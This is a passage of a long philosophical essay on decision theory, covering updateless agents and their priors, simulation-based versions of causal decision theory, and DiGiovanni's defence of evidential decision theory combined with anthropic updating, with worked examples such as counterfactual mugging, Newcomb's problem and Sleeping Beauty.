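An agent that conditionalises can largely recover from a poor prior as evidence accumulates. An updateless agent can too when the planning assumptions hold, but not when it deals with certain predictors. Suppose its prior assigned 2% probability to a theory of physics that experiments have since refuted. A predictor asks the agent for $100 and explains that it would have given the agent $10,000 if the theory had been true and the agent was disposed to pay. Paying has an expected value of 0.02 × $10,000 − 0.98 × $100 = $102 under the prior, so the agent pays however conclusive the experiments were.

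Demski acknowledges that this dependence on a prior is a drawback. For each problem that meets observation calibration, there is an updateless policy with the best average result, but finding it requires the right probabilities, which the agent isn't given. CDT and EDT need only the agent's current credences and, for CDT, its beliefs about causes. *UDT1.01* criticises updateless theories for putting an enormous amount of information about the world into the prior without explaining where it came from. It proposes considering a narrower range of environments, in which an agent could learn from experience what kinds of predictors exist and how well they can predict it.

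One candidate for the prior is the agent's credences at the start of its life, as in cohesive decision theory. But a newborn has no opinion about predictors, and an agent's earliest credences may be among its worst. For an artificial agent, one could use the designer's credences instead. A comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes a designer with unlimited time to write down, for every possible input, the response that looks best when the agent is built. The agent then gives the response that this designer would have written. This leaves open which prior the designer should use.

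Another option is to use the credences an agent has when it decides to become updateless. An agent that conditionalises has good reason to make this change if it expects to meet predictors. It would then pay on later coin tosses but refuse on any toss whose result it already knew when it made the change.

Discussing this option, Dai asks why the date of the change should matter so much. If you become updateless as an adult, you might reflect that had you understood these arguments at fifteen, you would have made the change then, with different credences. That you didn't is a historical accident, and you could correct it by acting as if you had. The reply to Dai was that an adult who never made the earlier commitment has made no mistake from her present point of view. Someone who becomes updateless only because she expects better results from now on can give this reply. It is harder to give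 for someone who thinks that updating was always the wrong way to choose, because she has no reason to treat evidence she received before the change differently from evidence she receives after it.

She might appeal to an idealised prior, the credences a perfectly reasonable agent would have before receiving any evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether only one such set of credences is reasonable. If several are, two reasonable agents could share all their evidence, agree that the theory of physics is false, and still disagree about whether to pay.

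### A mathematical coin

The predictor could use a mathematical fact instead of a coin. Suppose it calculates the trillionth digit of π. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks you for $100. If the digit is even, the predictor gives you $10,000, provided that you would have paid had the digit been odd. You check the calculation and confirm that the digit is odd.

Before anyone calculated the digit, you would reasonably have had a credence of about 0.5 that it was odd. At that credence, paying is worth $4,950, as with an ordinary coin, and you would have wanted to commit to it. But if your prior is logically omniscient, it assigns probability 1 to the digit's actual parity. Paying is then worth −$100 even under the prior, so an updateless agent refuses.

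If you pay in the ordinary case because you would have wanted to commit yourself, you have the same reason to pay here. The coin could have landed heads, whereas if the trillionth digit is odd, it is even in no possible world, and you could never have received the $10,000. This difference might seem to support the second answer, but you could not have used it to decide whether to commit yourself when you first heard about the game.

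A prior that left all of mathematics uncertain would also cause trouble. The agent has to calculate which policy is best, and it may judge badly if it ignores the results of its own calculations. It needs a prior that leaves the trillionth digit uncertain but settles enough mathematics to evaluate policies. One could use the prices that a logical inductor sets on some early day, but there is no obvious day to choose. Prices from an earlier day leave more facts undecided, so the agent can profit from more bargains of this kind, but they also make its judgements about which bargains are worth making less reliable.

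Choosing a policy is harder when other reasoners are involved. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly commits to going straight wins if the other can still respond, but if both commit, they crash. Each therefore has a reason to commit before learning what the other has done. When agents predict one another by reasoning, an agent may "move first" by stopping its reasoning earlier and refusing to take the other's likely response into account. An agent that ignores what it has worked out about its opponent is harder to pressure into swerving, but two such agents may both commit and crash. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai lists this problem as unsolved and says it isn't clear how to make an agent updateless about logic.

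### Conceiving of new possibilities

So far the agent has been aware of all the possibilities but unsure which is actual. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider agents that have never thought of some relevant hypothesis. An agent might commit itself to a policy and later become aware of a possibility that would have led it to choose differently. They propose that the agent then construct a new prior that includes this possibility and follow whichever policy is best under that prior.

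Suppose an agent has decided to pay in counterfactual mugging. It then thinks of the second kind of predictor mentioned earlier, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse the first. After reflection, it concludes that it should have given a probability of 0.4 to meeting the second kind and 0.6 to meeting the first. Under the revised prior, paying is worth 0.6 × $4,950 = $2,970 and refusing is worth 0.4 × $10,000 = $4,000. The agent should now refuse, even if the first predictor is the one it has met.

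The agent hasn't conditionalised on the result of the toss. In the revised prior, heads still has a probability of 0.5. If the agent had given the second kind of predictor a probability of only 0.2, it would have kept paying after tails. An agent that conditionalises refuses to pay in either case, because it knows it has lost the toss.

In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, a reader objected that an agent gives up value if it can revoke its commitments. The reply was that the agent loses no expected value in the relevant sense, because it does what would have been best under the prior it now thinks it should have started with. When it made the commitment, it knew it might not have considered every possibility, and it can reasonably defer to its better-informed later self.

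This works only if the agent can decide how probable a new hypothesis should have been without being influenced by what it has since observed, which may be difficult. An agent that has just lost a coin toss has an incentive to think of predictors who reward refusal, and could easily exaggerate their prior probability. Other agents might also suggest hypotheses to release it from a commitment it would have done better to keep. An agent that never revised its prior would avoid this manipulation, but it would remain bound by commitments it made out of ignorance.

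### Doing worse than causal decision theorists

Dai is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track. One reason is that UDT assumes an agent can inspect its own source code and work out how its choices are logically related to those of others. People can't do this, so it is unclear how they should estimate these correlations.

The claim that updateless agents end up richer is also open to doubt. Suppose that 95% of a population follows UDT and the rest follow CDT. Random pairs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and neither player can tell which theory the other follows. If both players cooperate, they get $3 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing.

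Followers of UDT reason alike, so they expect to make the same choice. They cooperate because each can then expect 0.95 × $3 = $2.85, whereas each would get $1 if they all defected. Followers of CDT defect and can expect 0.95 × $5 + 0.05 × $1 = $4.80.

A defender of UDT can reply that the two groups don't have the same opportunities. If the followers of UDT copied the defectors, most of their opponents would defect too. This answer is reasonable, but it resembles the two-boxer's complaint that Newcomb's predictor gives one-boxers better opportunities. Someone who rejects that complaint, and judges a theory only by how rich its followers become, has to explain why the comparison doesn't favour CDT here.

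The case is also awkward for the view that decision theory is about designing agents. A comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes two people who each design a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma against the other's, with the source code hidden. If each designer thinks the other's decision is independent of their own, each will want their program to defect. A program that does what its designer would have wanted will then defect, even against another program that follows the same rule.

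## Changing self-locating beliefs to suit causal decision theory

An updateless agent ignores what it has learned when it ranks policies. One can also try to reach the same policies while keeping both CDT and conditionalisation, by reconsidering what the agent knows about its own position. If a predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent may be unable to tell whether it is the original or the simulation.

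### Being the simulation

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a detailed simulation of the agent before filling the opaque box, and the simulated agent has the same thoughts and experiences as the real one. An agent looking at the boxes might then have credence 1/2 that it is the simulation. If it is, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If it is the real agent, one-boxing costs it $1,000. According to CDT, one-boxing is therefore better by

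1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500.

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* emphasises that this involves no backward causation, because the simulated choice comes before the prediction. The figure is about half the difference between a one-boxer's $1,000,000 and a two-boxer's $1,000, because the agent makes two choices and CDT counts the effect of only one at a time.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that simulation is the only way to predict people almost perfectly. Someone's choice might depend on whether a particular memory surfaces, or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation, and statistics about other people can't capture this. If he is right, the intuition in favour of taking one box from a nearly perfect predictor doesn't favour EDT, because CDT also recommends taking one box. Neal recommends taking both boxes when a less accurate predictor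 relies on statistics.

He assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, so an accurate enough simulation would be conscious. Someone who thinks the simulation would behave like her but experience nothing can reply that she knows she is conscious, so she knows she isn't the simulation.

The argument also assumes that the agent, if it is a simulation, cares how much money the real participant gets. A simulation will probably end soon after it chooses, so it can't spend the money itself. If it cares only about itself, its choice makes no difference to it, so the agent should choose as if it were real, and CDT again recommends two boxes. Neal finds such indifference to the real participant bizarre in someone whose thoughts are nearly identical to that participant's and who may be that participant. He adds that who "I" am changes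 from minute to minute, so a concern this narrow would also exclude one's own future self.

The same reasoning applies to counterfactual mugging. Suppose that if the coin lands heads, the predictor simulates you hearing that it landed tails, to see whether you pay. On hearing this, you are equally likely to be the real person after tails or the simulation after heads. Under CDT, paying then has an expected value of $4,950, the same as from the prior. You have conditionalised on everything you learned, which doesn't include the coin having landed tails, because the simulation hears the same words.

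### A predictor who is right 75% of the time

Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor who fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 if the agent one-boxes and 0.25 if it two-boxes. Judged from the prior, one-boxing is worth 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.25 × $1,001,000 + 0.75 × $1,000 = $251,000.

One mechanism that would produce these probabilities starts with a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor fills the box with probability 1/2. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. The agent chooses once after heads and twice after tails, so it is in Beauty's position.

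| Where the agent might be | Credence under thirding | Credence under halving | What one-boxing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real agent after heads | 1/3 | 1/2 | −$1,000 |
| Real agent after tails | 1/3 | 1/4 | −$1,000 |
| Simulation after tails | 1/3 | 1/4 | +$1,000,000 |

CDT favours one-boxing by about $332,667 under thirding and by $249,250 under halving. The two rules disagree only if the predictor is barely better than chance. If it runs a simulation with probability s and otherwise fills the box at random, a thirder who follows CDT calculates the advantage of one-boxing as

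(s × $1,000,000 − $1,000) / (1 + s).

The numerator is the advantage judged from the prior, so this agent takes one box exactly when that is the better policy, i.e. when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. A halver who follows CDT takes one box when the accuracy exceeds about 50.1%.

### Dependence functions

Many correlations are more complicated than this. Cooper and colleagues call anything whose behaviour is correlated with the agent's policy, such as a predictor or a twin, a "dependant". A dependence function F maps the probabilities with which the agent performs each act to the corresponding probabilities for the dependant. When there are two acts, F is a curve. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the 75% predictor fills the box with probability F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p. For an exact copy of the agent, F(p) = p. F describes what the agent should expect of the dependant given its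 own policy, but not why the two are correlated.

Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who reason alike but care only about their own sentences. Theodora has to choose twice, and a drug makes her forget the first occasion. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea chooses once, and her utilities are:

| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
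|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This rises from 1/6 when Dorothea always defects to 5/6 when she always cooperates. Theodora, the more indecisive twin, never becomes certain what to do.

Dorothea can reproduce this curve by imagining that Theodora simulates her three times before each choice. With probability 5/6, Theodora then does what most of the simulations did, and with probability 1/6 she does the opposite. The probability that at least two of the three simulations cooperate is 3p² − 2p³, so Theodora cooperates with probability 1/6 + 2/3 × (3p² − 2p³), which equals F(p).

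In this model Dorothea makes seven choices in total, one as herself and three on each of Theodora's two occasions. Thirding gives her credence 1/7 that she is choosing as herself and 6/7 that she is a simulation. If she is choosing as herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only in the following circumstances:

- The other two simulations on that occasion disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Her cooperating then raises Theodora's probability of cooperating from 1/6 to 5/6.
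- Theodora also cooperates on her other occasion, which has probability F(p). Dorothea then gains 3.

Cooperating as a simulation is therefore worth 3 × 2/3 × 2p(1 − p) × F(p) = 4p(1 − p)F(p). The advantage of cooperating under CDT is

6/7 × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − 1/7 × 2.

One can compare this with the value of the whole policy, judged from the prior:

U(p) = 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

The slope of U(p) is 24p(1 − p)F(p) − 2, which is seven times the advantage under CDT. The slope is zero at the best policy, which is to cooperate with probability 0.88, so Dorothea is then indifferent between her two acts and CDT permits her to follow that policy. Without the simulations, CDT would recommend defecting.

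### When a simulation model exists

Cooper and colleagues prove that such a model can reproduce F exactly if and only if one can write F as a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts with no negative coefficients. With two acts, these probabilities are p and 1 − p. Each simulated choice contributes a factor of p or 1 − p, so a finite number of simulations always gives a polynomial of this kind.

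A simpler test applies when there are only two acts. Unless F is constant, it must be a polynomial that stays strictly between 0 and 1 whenever p does. The curve F(p) = 4p(1 − p) fails because it reaches 1 when p is 1/2. To match F(0) = 0, the dependant would have to defect whenever all its simulations defected. But if the agent cooperates half the time, there is some chance that every simulation defects, so the dependant couldn't be certain to cooperate, as F(1/2) = 1 requires.

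If F is continuous, simulations can still approximate it arbitrarily closely. The dependant could sample the agent's choice a thousand times, note how often the agent cooperated, and apply F to that frequency. As the number of samples grows, the best policies in the approximate problems approach the best policies in the original. Since CDT permits the best policy in each approximate problem, it permits policies that come ever closer to the ones the agent wants. On its own, this is a weak recommendation, because with oddly chosen approximations almost any policy can be a limit of permitted ones.

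### Generalised generalised thirding

Cooper and colleagues also give a rule that needs no explicit simulations, which they call generalised generalised thirding. It applies when F is differentiable, meaning that its curve has a definite slope everywhere. Let a be 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. If the agent shifts its policy from p a small fraction ε of the way towards a, the rule describes the dependant's response as

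F(p + ε(a − p)) ≈ F(p) + ε × ρ × (τ(a) − F(p)).

Here τ(a) is a probability towards which the dependant moves, and the weight ρ measures how fast it moves. Both can vary with p. The agent's credence that it is choosing as a particular dependant is proportional to ρ multiplied by the expected number of times that dependant acts. When the agent considers doing a in that position, it assumes that the dependant will cooperate with probability τ(a).

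In a second version of the twins' problem, Dorothea takes medication that makes her choose at random 20% of the time, so a policy of p leads her to cooperate with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora cooperates on both occasions with that same probability, which means she cooperates on each occasion with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). This square root isn't a polynomial in p, so no finite number of simulations reproduces it exactly. From the prior, Dorothea's policy is worth 2 + 0.8p + 0.1, so she should always cooperate.

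Cooper and colleagues assign a weight of 0.8 to the medicated Dorothea and 2 to Theodora, who acts twice. Dorothea's credence that she is choosing as herself is then 0.8/(0.8 + 2 × 2) = 1/6. In that position, cooperating costs her 2. In Theodora's position, it raises the probability that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. CDT values cooperating above defecting by

5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6,

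whatever policy she expects to follow, so it permits only the best one.

The general theorem is that, if every dependence function is differentiable, CDT with these beliefs permits a policy exactly when the slope of prior expected utility at that policy is not positive in the direction of any act. A positive slope would mean that a better policy existed, so CDT permits every ex ante optimal policy. The theorem extends the earlier result for exact copies to predictors and twins who are only partly like the agent.

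### Worse policies, and problems with no solution

A policy can pass this test without being the best. In the first version of the twins' problem, CDT permits three policies:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Value from the prior | Does CDT permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

The second policy is the worst one available. The slope of U(p) is zero there because U(p) is at a minimum, and CDT's calculation gives the same result at a minimum as at a maximum. Dorothea is unlikely to stay there, since any small increase in p makes cooperating look better and any small decrease makes defecting look better. Always defecting is more stable, because if every simulation defects, one simulation switching to cooperating never changes the majority.

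The gap between the best policy and one that CDT permits can be much larger. Neal describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority. The best policy is to take one box with probability 0.99983, which is worth eight cents more than the $1,000,000 from always taking one. But CDT also permits always taking both boxes, which is worth $1,000. An agent that expects its other selves to take both boxes has no reason to take only one, even if it is probably a simulation.

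For some discontinuous dependence functions, CDT doesn't permit the best policy under any reasonable self-locating beliefs. Cooper and colleagues prove this with an example in which a predictor has poisoned a bottle of wine if the agent's policy gives any positive probability to drinking it. The agent values drinking good wine at 1, not drinking at 0 and drinking poison at −100, so its best policy is never to drink. Suppose it expects to follow that policy. If it is the real agent, the wine is safe, and drinking would be better by 1. If it is part of the predictor's reasoning, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink whether or not the wine is poisoned. CDT therefore recommends drinking if the agent has any positive credence in being the real agent.

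In the proof, beliefs are reasonable if they meet two conditions. First, the agent must give some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and must think that its choice in that position affects what the copy does. Second, it must give no credence to situations that can't arise under its policy. An agent that violated the second condition could refuse the wine because it worried that someone had already poisoned it, even though it was certain that nobody had.

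The approach also requires the agent and its simulations to randomise independently. Suppose an agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes, and the predictor has put $3 in whichever box its simulation of the agent didn't choose. If the simulation chose neither, the predictor picked a box at random. When the agent and the simulation always make the same choice, buying a box loses $1, so the best policy is to buy nothing. Yet if the agent expects to buy nothing, it believes that each box is equally likely to contain the money. As the real agent, it would gain $0.50 on average by buying one, and as the simulation it would lose nothing, so under CDT it should buy.

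### Beliefs about one's location, or weights

If a predictor runs simulations, an agent's credence that it is one of them is an ordinary self-locating belief, which should depend on how many simulations there are and what they experience. The proposal then requires no exception to conditionalisation, and it supports one-boxing only to the extent that the agent has reason to think the predictor runs simulations.

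When nobody runs a simulation, it is harder to say what the credences are about. Cooper and colleagues suggest that whether an agent identifies with something should perhaps depend only on how that thing behaves. The suggestion has some appeal for an exact copy, or for a prediction certain to match the agent's act. But nothing in Theodora behaves as Dorothea does, and the three simulated choices come from a way of rewriting her dependence function.

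The function doesn't determine the credences, either. Suppose the 75% predictor always simulates the agent, but a quarter of the time does the opposite of what the result calls for. The probability of a full box is still 0.25 + 0.5p, but the agent's credence that it is the simulation rises from 1/3 to 1/2. CDT's recommendation stays the same, because the simulation's choice now has a smaller effect on the box. Similarly, Cooper and colleagues use a different model for the case of the medicated twin, in which Dorothea's credence that she is choosing as herself is 1/3 rather than 1/6. At most one of these mechanisms is correct if there is a simulation, and if there isn't one, no fact about the world favours either number.

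Cooper and colleagues require that self-locating beliefs not depend on the agent's utilities. Without this restriction, one could justify almost any act by adjusting the agent's credences until CDT recommended it. The credences they propose depend only on how the problem works and what policy the agent has, so doubling a prize doesn't change them. The restriction keeps these credences from being simply wishful thinking, but it doesn't make them accurate.

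These self-locating beliefs can also conflict with the agent's evidence. If the twins wear shoes of different colours, Dorothea can look down and see that she isn't Theodora. Conditionalising on this would reduce her credence in being Theodora to zero, and she would again defect under CDT. Cooper and colleagues therefore allow an agent to give credence to being in positions where the observations differ from its own. This is reasonable if Theodora simulates Dorothea in full, including her shoes. Otherwise, the proposal gives up conditionalisation, which it seemed to preserve.

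Neal accepts the simulation argument in cases that involve a simulation, but recommends defecting in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. He points out that one player's choice may be a good guide to another's only because they are the same type of person. The first player's choice would then be an equally good guide to the choice of any third person of that type, so it isn't a prediction about anyone in particular.

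Conitzer devised a way to separate beliefs from their practical results in the Sleeping Beauty problem. In his version, Beauty receives her rewards at once, in chocolate, and cares only about the next few moments. Her other awakenings then don't matter, and her choices should reflect only where she thinks she is. Suppose we likewise let Dorothea choose between a chocolate if she is choosing as herself and a chocolate if she is one of three simulations in Theodora's head. With credences of 1/7 and 6/7, she should pick the second. If there are no simulations, she will certainly get no chocolate, and she could have worked this out by looking around the room.

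It seems better to regard these numbers as weights that make CDT's calculation follow the slope of the policy's prior value. They do this very well, whatever one thinks of the general objection to fitting beliefs to a decision theory. But Dorothea needs to know her dependence function to find the weights, and if she knows it, she can calculate U(p) directly. She would then choose to cooperate with probability 0.88, without risking settling on a policy of always defecting.

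## The case for updating anyway

An agent that follows EDT and updates on self-locating evidence can lose money in ways it could have foreseen. The proposals so far try to fix this by changing either the agent's beliefs or how it chooses. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, by Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, denies that it needs fixing. DiGiovanni defends agents that combine EDT with either thirding or a self-sampling assumption whose reference class contains every observer at every moment, and he accepts that they will take the bets critics object to.

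DiGiovanni thinks the critics rely on a view he calls pragmatism. Pragmatists hold that you should endorse an update rule only if you choose acts by the resulting credences and those choices meet practical standards, such as avoiding guaranteed losses. They also hold that nothing else could count in favour of an update rule. If they are wrong about that, you might have good reasons for a belief that leads you to bet badly.

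### Committing on Sunday

The thirder in Briggs's Dutch book follows EDT, accepts one bet on Sunday and another whenever she wakes, and is certain to lose money overall. DiGiovanni asks when she makes a mistake. Suppose the small sum that makes each bet favourable is ten cents. On Sunday, she values the Sunday bet alone at $0.15, the awakening bets alone at −$4.85, and all the bets together at −$4.70. If she can bind herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the Sunday bet. She would pay up to $4.85 to do so, because she knows she will otherwise accept every bet.

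If she has no way to commit, she wakes with credence 2/3 in tails, and the awakening bet is worth about $0.17 to her whether or not she took the earlier one. DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to refuse it. EDT recommends the best available act, and committing was available only on Sunday. The policy looks bad if heads and tails get equal weight, but she no longer weights them equally. Similarly, he thinks that in counterfactual mugging you should commit to paying if you get the chance beforehand, but not pay if you first hear of the game after losing the toss.

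So a bookmaker can't exploit an updating agent that foresees the bets and can commit in time to how it will respond. An agent that can't commit will still lose money, and DiGiovanni has to explain why this loss isn't a sign of irrationality.

### Earlier and later selves

His explanation, which DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* develops at more length, draws on a thesis from Brian Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015). Hedden argues that when we judge whether someone is rational, her relation to her past self is not importantly different from her relation to another person. Two rational people can foreseeably end up worse off than they might have been, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If Beauty on Sunday and Beauty on Monday are like two people, their combined loss doesn't show that either was irrational.

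DiGiovanni argues that deciding on Sunday what to do on Monday doesn't bind Beauty to do it. People usually carry out their intentions because nothing relevant has changed, or because they still have another reason to, as when someone's conscience makes her keep a friend's secret. An agent looking at a full transparent box has learned something relevant, and leaving the $1,000 behind no longer gains it anything. DiGiovanni worries that people overestimate how firmly they have committed themselves, and so may give up money for a commitment they never really made.

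DiGiovanni applies this to a case from Derek Parfit, in which a driver rescues you from the desert only if he predicts that you will pay him in the city. In the desert, you would gladly set a bomb to blow off your arm if you failed to pay. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why you shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni thinks this is like asking why your mother, who cares about your survival as much as you do, shouldn't burn $5 because a harmless driver demands it once you are safe. The comparison will persuade only those who already think that being the person whose choice the driver predicted gives you no special reason to pay.

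Hedden's thesis also creates a problem for defenders of conditionalisation. If an agent's earlier and later credences in effect belong to different agents, Lewis's Dutch book no longer supports the rule. Hedden accepts that his thesis conflicts with conditionalisation as a norm linking credences at different times. Builes's *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief* describes a replacement that concerns only one time and amounts to conditionalising one's ur-priors on all one's present evidence.

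Other philosophers defend norms that span time. Abelard Podgorski, in *A Reply to the Synchronist* (2016), argues that such norms govern processes and that Hedden's arguments don't undermine them. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (2025), discusses a case in which a brain in a vat has come to match your brain exactly. You can't tell from your present experiences which brain is yours. Schwarz thinks you should still keep your earlier, well-supported belief that you are not in a vat. If only present evidence mattered, you would have to become much less sure of this.

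*Diachronic Dutch book arguments* raises a doubt about Dutch books that doesn't depend on treating past selves as other people. It contends that Briggs's test for separating incoherence from self-doubt misclassifies some cases of self-doubt as incoherence, which reopens the question of whether to trust any Dutch book that extends over time.

### Beliefs that depend on values

DiGiovanni next argues that beliefs shouldn't vary with an agent's decision theory. If Beauty picks her update rule to suit her bets, her waking credence in heads will be 1/3 under CDT and 1/2 under EDT. But few people are certain which theory is right. If she considered them equally plausible and averaged, her credence would be 5/12, and reading an argument about decision theory could change her credence that a fair coin landed heads.

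An agent's credences would also depend on how much it cared about others. To bet at the right odds in the calculator case, an agent needs a credence of 0.99 in X if it cares only about its own winnings, but 0.5 if it cares about every copy's. An agent that came to care more about its copies' winnings would have to become less sure of a piece of arithmetic. DiGiovanni can't think of any other subject on which beliefs should depend on values in this way.

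This is a good objection to adopting double halving because it suits EDT, or to adjusting self-locating beliefs until CDT gives the desired answer. It is weaker against choosing a policy from the prior. Before the reading, an agent with credence 0.5 in X favours betting at 99 to 1 whether it cares about one copy or all of them. Its values affect how it ranks policies, but not the credences it starts with.

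Christiano would add that "belief" is only a name for the odds at which an agent bets. DiGiovanni considers beliefs more basic than betting odds. In his view, an agent should first work out how likely various hypotheses are, using principles that seem right on reflection, and then choose an act. Someone who made only one decision in their whole life could never face a series of losing bets, but would still need beliefs.

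He also finds it arbitrary that Christiano uses principles such as simplicity to choose a prior but not to choose an update rule. Christiano could answer that EDT can't calculate anything without a prior, whereas his formula for the calculator bet gives the right odds without a separate update. One can therefore accept epistemic reasons for a prior and still consider the update unnecessary.

This dispute reflects a disagreement about where decision theory should start. In *Winning isn't enough* (2024), Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that telling agents to do whatever "wins" gives little guidance without saying what counts as winning. In Beauty's case, that means saying whether to judge her bets by Sunday's credences or Monday's. In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), DiGiovanni imagines a friend who feels that he should play an unfamiliar dice game and concludes from this feeling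 that he will probably win. Changing one's credence in heads to avoid a bad series of bets seems to DiGiovanni like the same mistake. He would keep the credence and use a commitment to avoid the series. He grants that his reasoning arguably undermines most Dutch book arguments.

A reader of DiGiovanni's defence compares combining EDT and thirding to following a recipe for purple paint. You can add the red before the blue or after it, but good arguments for each order are not an argument for adding red twice. Similarly, thirding accounts for Beauty's second awakening in her credences and EDT accounts for it in her payoffs, so combining them counts it twice. DiGiovanni replies that thirding is about what the world is like and EDT is about what to do, so they aren't two methods for the same task. The reader is right about where the extra weight comes from, but the comparison shows that the weight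 is an error only if Beauty's aim is to carry out the policy that was best on Sunday.

### "How likely was I to exist?"

If bets can't justify an update rule, something else has to. DiGiovanni derives his two preferred rules by asking how probable your evidence is in a given world. As before, let n(w) be the number of observers in world w who have your present evidence, and N(w) the number of all observers there. An observer here is a person at a moment, so Beauty counts once for each awakening. Then:

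P(I have this evidence | w) = P(I exist | w) × Σ P(I am observer i | w, I exist)

The sum runs over the observers in w who have the evidence. DiGiovanni suggests that "I" refers to a first-person perspective which, in the absence of other information, is equally likely to belong to any observer. Each term is then 1/N(w), and the formula becomes:

P(I have this evidence | w) = P(I exist | w) × n(w) / N(w)

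The remaining question is how likely you were to exist, which DiGiovanni admits is a strange thing to ask. If you were certain to exist in any world suitable for you, the result is n(w)/N(w), the self-sampling rule. If your chance of existing was proportional to the number of observers, N(w) cancels, leaving n(w), the self-indication rule, or thirding.

The two rules often agree. In the red-jacket case, there are ten people however the coin lands, but only one gets a red jacket after heads, while all ten do after tails. Someone who finds herself in a red jacket therefore has evidence that was ten times as likely given tails. Both rules raise her credence in tails to 10/11, whereas double halving leaves it at 1/2. It is hard to see why she should ignore that she would probably have had no jacket after heads.

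The derivation is less convincing where no random process assigned anyone a position. The ten people existed before the coin toss, and chance then determined who got a jacket, but no comparable process placed Beauty's perspective in one awakening rather than another. A defender of double halving can say that each observer was bound to be the one she is, so there was nothing to assign. A critic in the discussion objects that DiGiovanni adopts a different view without arguing against this one. DiGiovanni claims only that his reading of "I" is plausible, and he has some sympathy for double halving, but he rejects using bets to decide between them.

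A more awkward problem is Builes's argument that anyone who accepts Hedden's thesis should be a double halver. On this view, Beauty should care only about the accuracy of her present credence. She doesn't know which awakening this is, so for the tails world she averages the accuracy over both. The credence in heads with the highest expected accuracy is then 1/2, and it stays 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday, because each world then has only one awakening she might be having. Builes objects to adding the accuracies instead, because Beauty would then have to count her own other awakening but ignore the awakening of a duplicate created on Tuesday, and Hedden's thesis rules out treating the two differently.

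A thirder can resist this argument. Builes gives the two worlds equal weight before averaging, which is what the thirder disputes. If Beauty considers all three awakenings equally likely, the expected Brier penalty of a present credence h in heads is

1/3 × (1 − h)² + 2/3 × h²,

which is lowest when h is 1/3. She can therefore care only about her present accuracy and remain a thirder.

Builes also considers thirders who count duplicates as they count awakenings. Hannes Leitgeb imagines two equally likely models of the universe, one in which history happens once and one in which it repeats for ever. Thirding then seems to require certainty that history repeats, because the repeating universe contains infinitely many observers with your evidence. Self-sampling avoids this, since repeating a history doesn't change the fraction of its observers who have any particular evidence. DiGiovanni finds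 self-sampling somewhat more compelling than self-indication.

### Whether double halving passes the practical test

DiGiovanni also argues that pragmatists can't consistently prefer double halving to his own rules. Double halving makes EDT choose well only under certain assumptions about correlations and values, and Conitzer's white and black rooms case and the red jackets case both violate them. So anyone who rejects a belief because it leads to losing bets should reject double halving too.

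The critic who proposed the paint comparison replies that a flaw in one theory doesn't excuse a flaw in another. That is right, but DiGiovanni's argument requires only that betting results don't single out double halving as the correct belief for followers of EDT. The practical test instead singles out ranking whole policies from the prior, which avoids all these losses. Applied consistently, pragmatism therefore supports Christiano's recommendation to stop basing choices on updated credences.

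### A belief the agent never acts on

DiGiovanni argues that Beauty's later credence of 1/3 is still useful if she commits on Sunday to refusing the awakening bet, because she will use her credences whenever she faces a choice she hasn't committed to. EDT never required her to take an act that her commitment rules out, even if that act would have been best had she been free to take it.

DiGiovanni has faced the same question in a debate about imprecise credences. Adam Elga considers someone who has no exact credence in rain and is offered two bets in sequence. Suppose one wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't, and the other has the opposite payoffs. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, yet her imprecise credence seems to let her refuse each one. In *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, DiGiovanni suggests that she keep her imprecise credence and commit to accepting the second bet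 if she refuses the first.

A participant in the discussion raises the objection that her credence then serves no purpose, because the commitment protects her from sure losses only by overriding it. DiGiovanni replies that a belief can be reasonable even if it doesn't guide a particular choice. Elga's argument shows only that she should commit to avoiding sure losses. Another participant points out that adopting a precise credence she thinks unjustified would also mean overriding her own judgement.

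Beauty's expected credence explains why a commitment is worth $4.85 to her on Sunday. But if she commits once and for all to acting as an updateless agent would, her later credences will affect none of her choices. They could still be her answer to the question of how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Pragmatists deny that this question has an answer apart from how she should bet, while DiGiovanni thinks it does. No further bet could settle this disagreement, because she would behave exactly like someone without those credences.

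### Would updating agents replace themselves?

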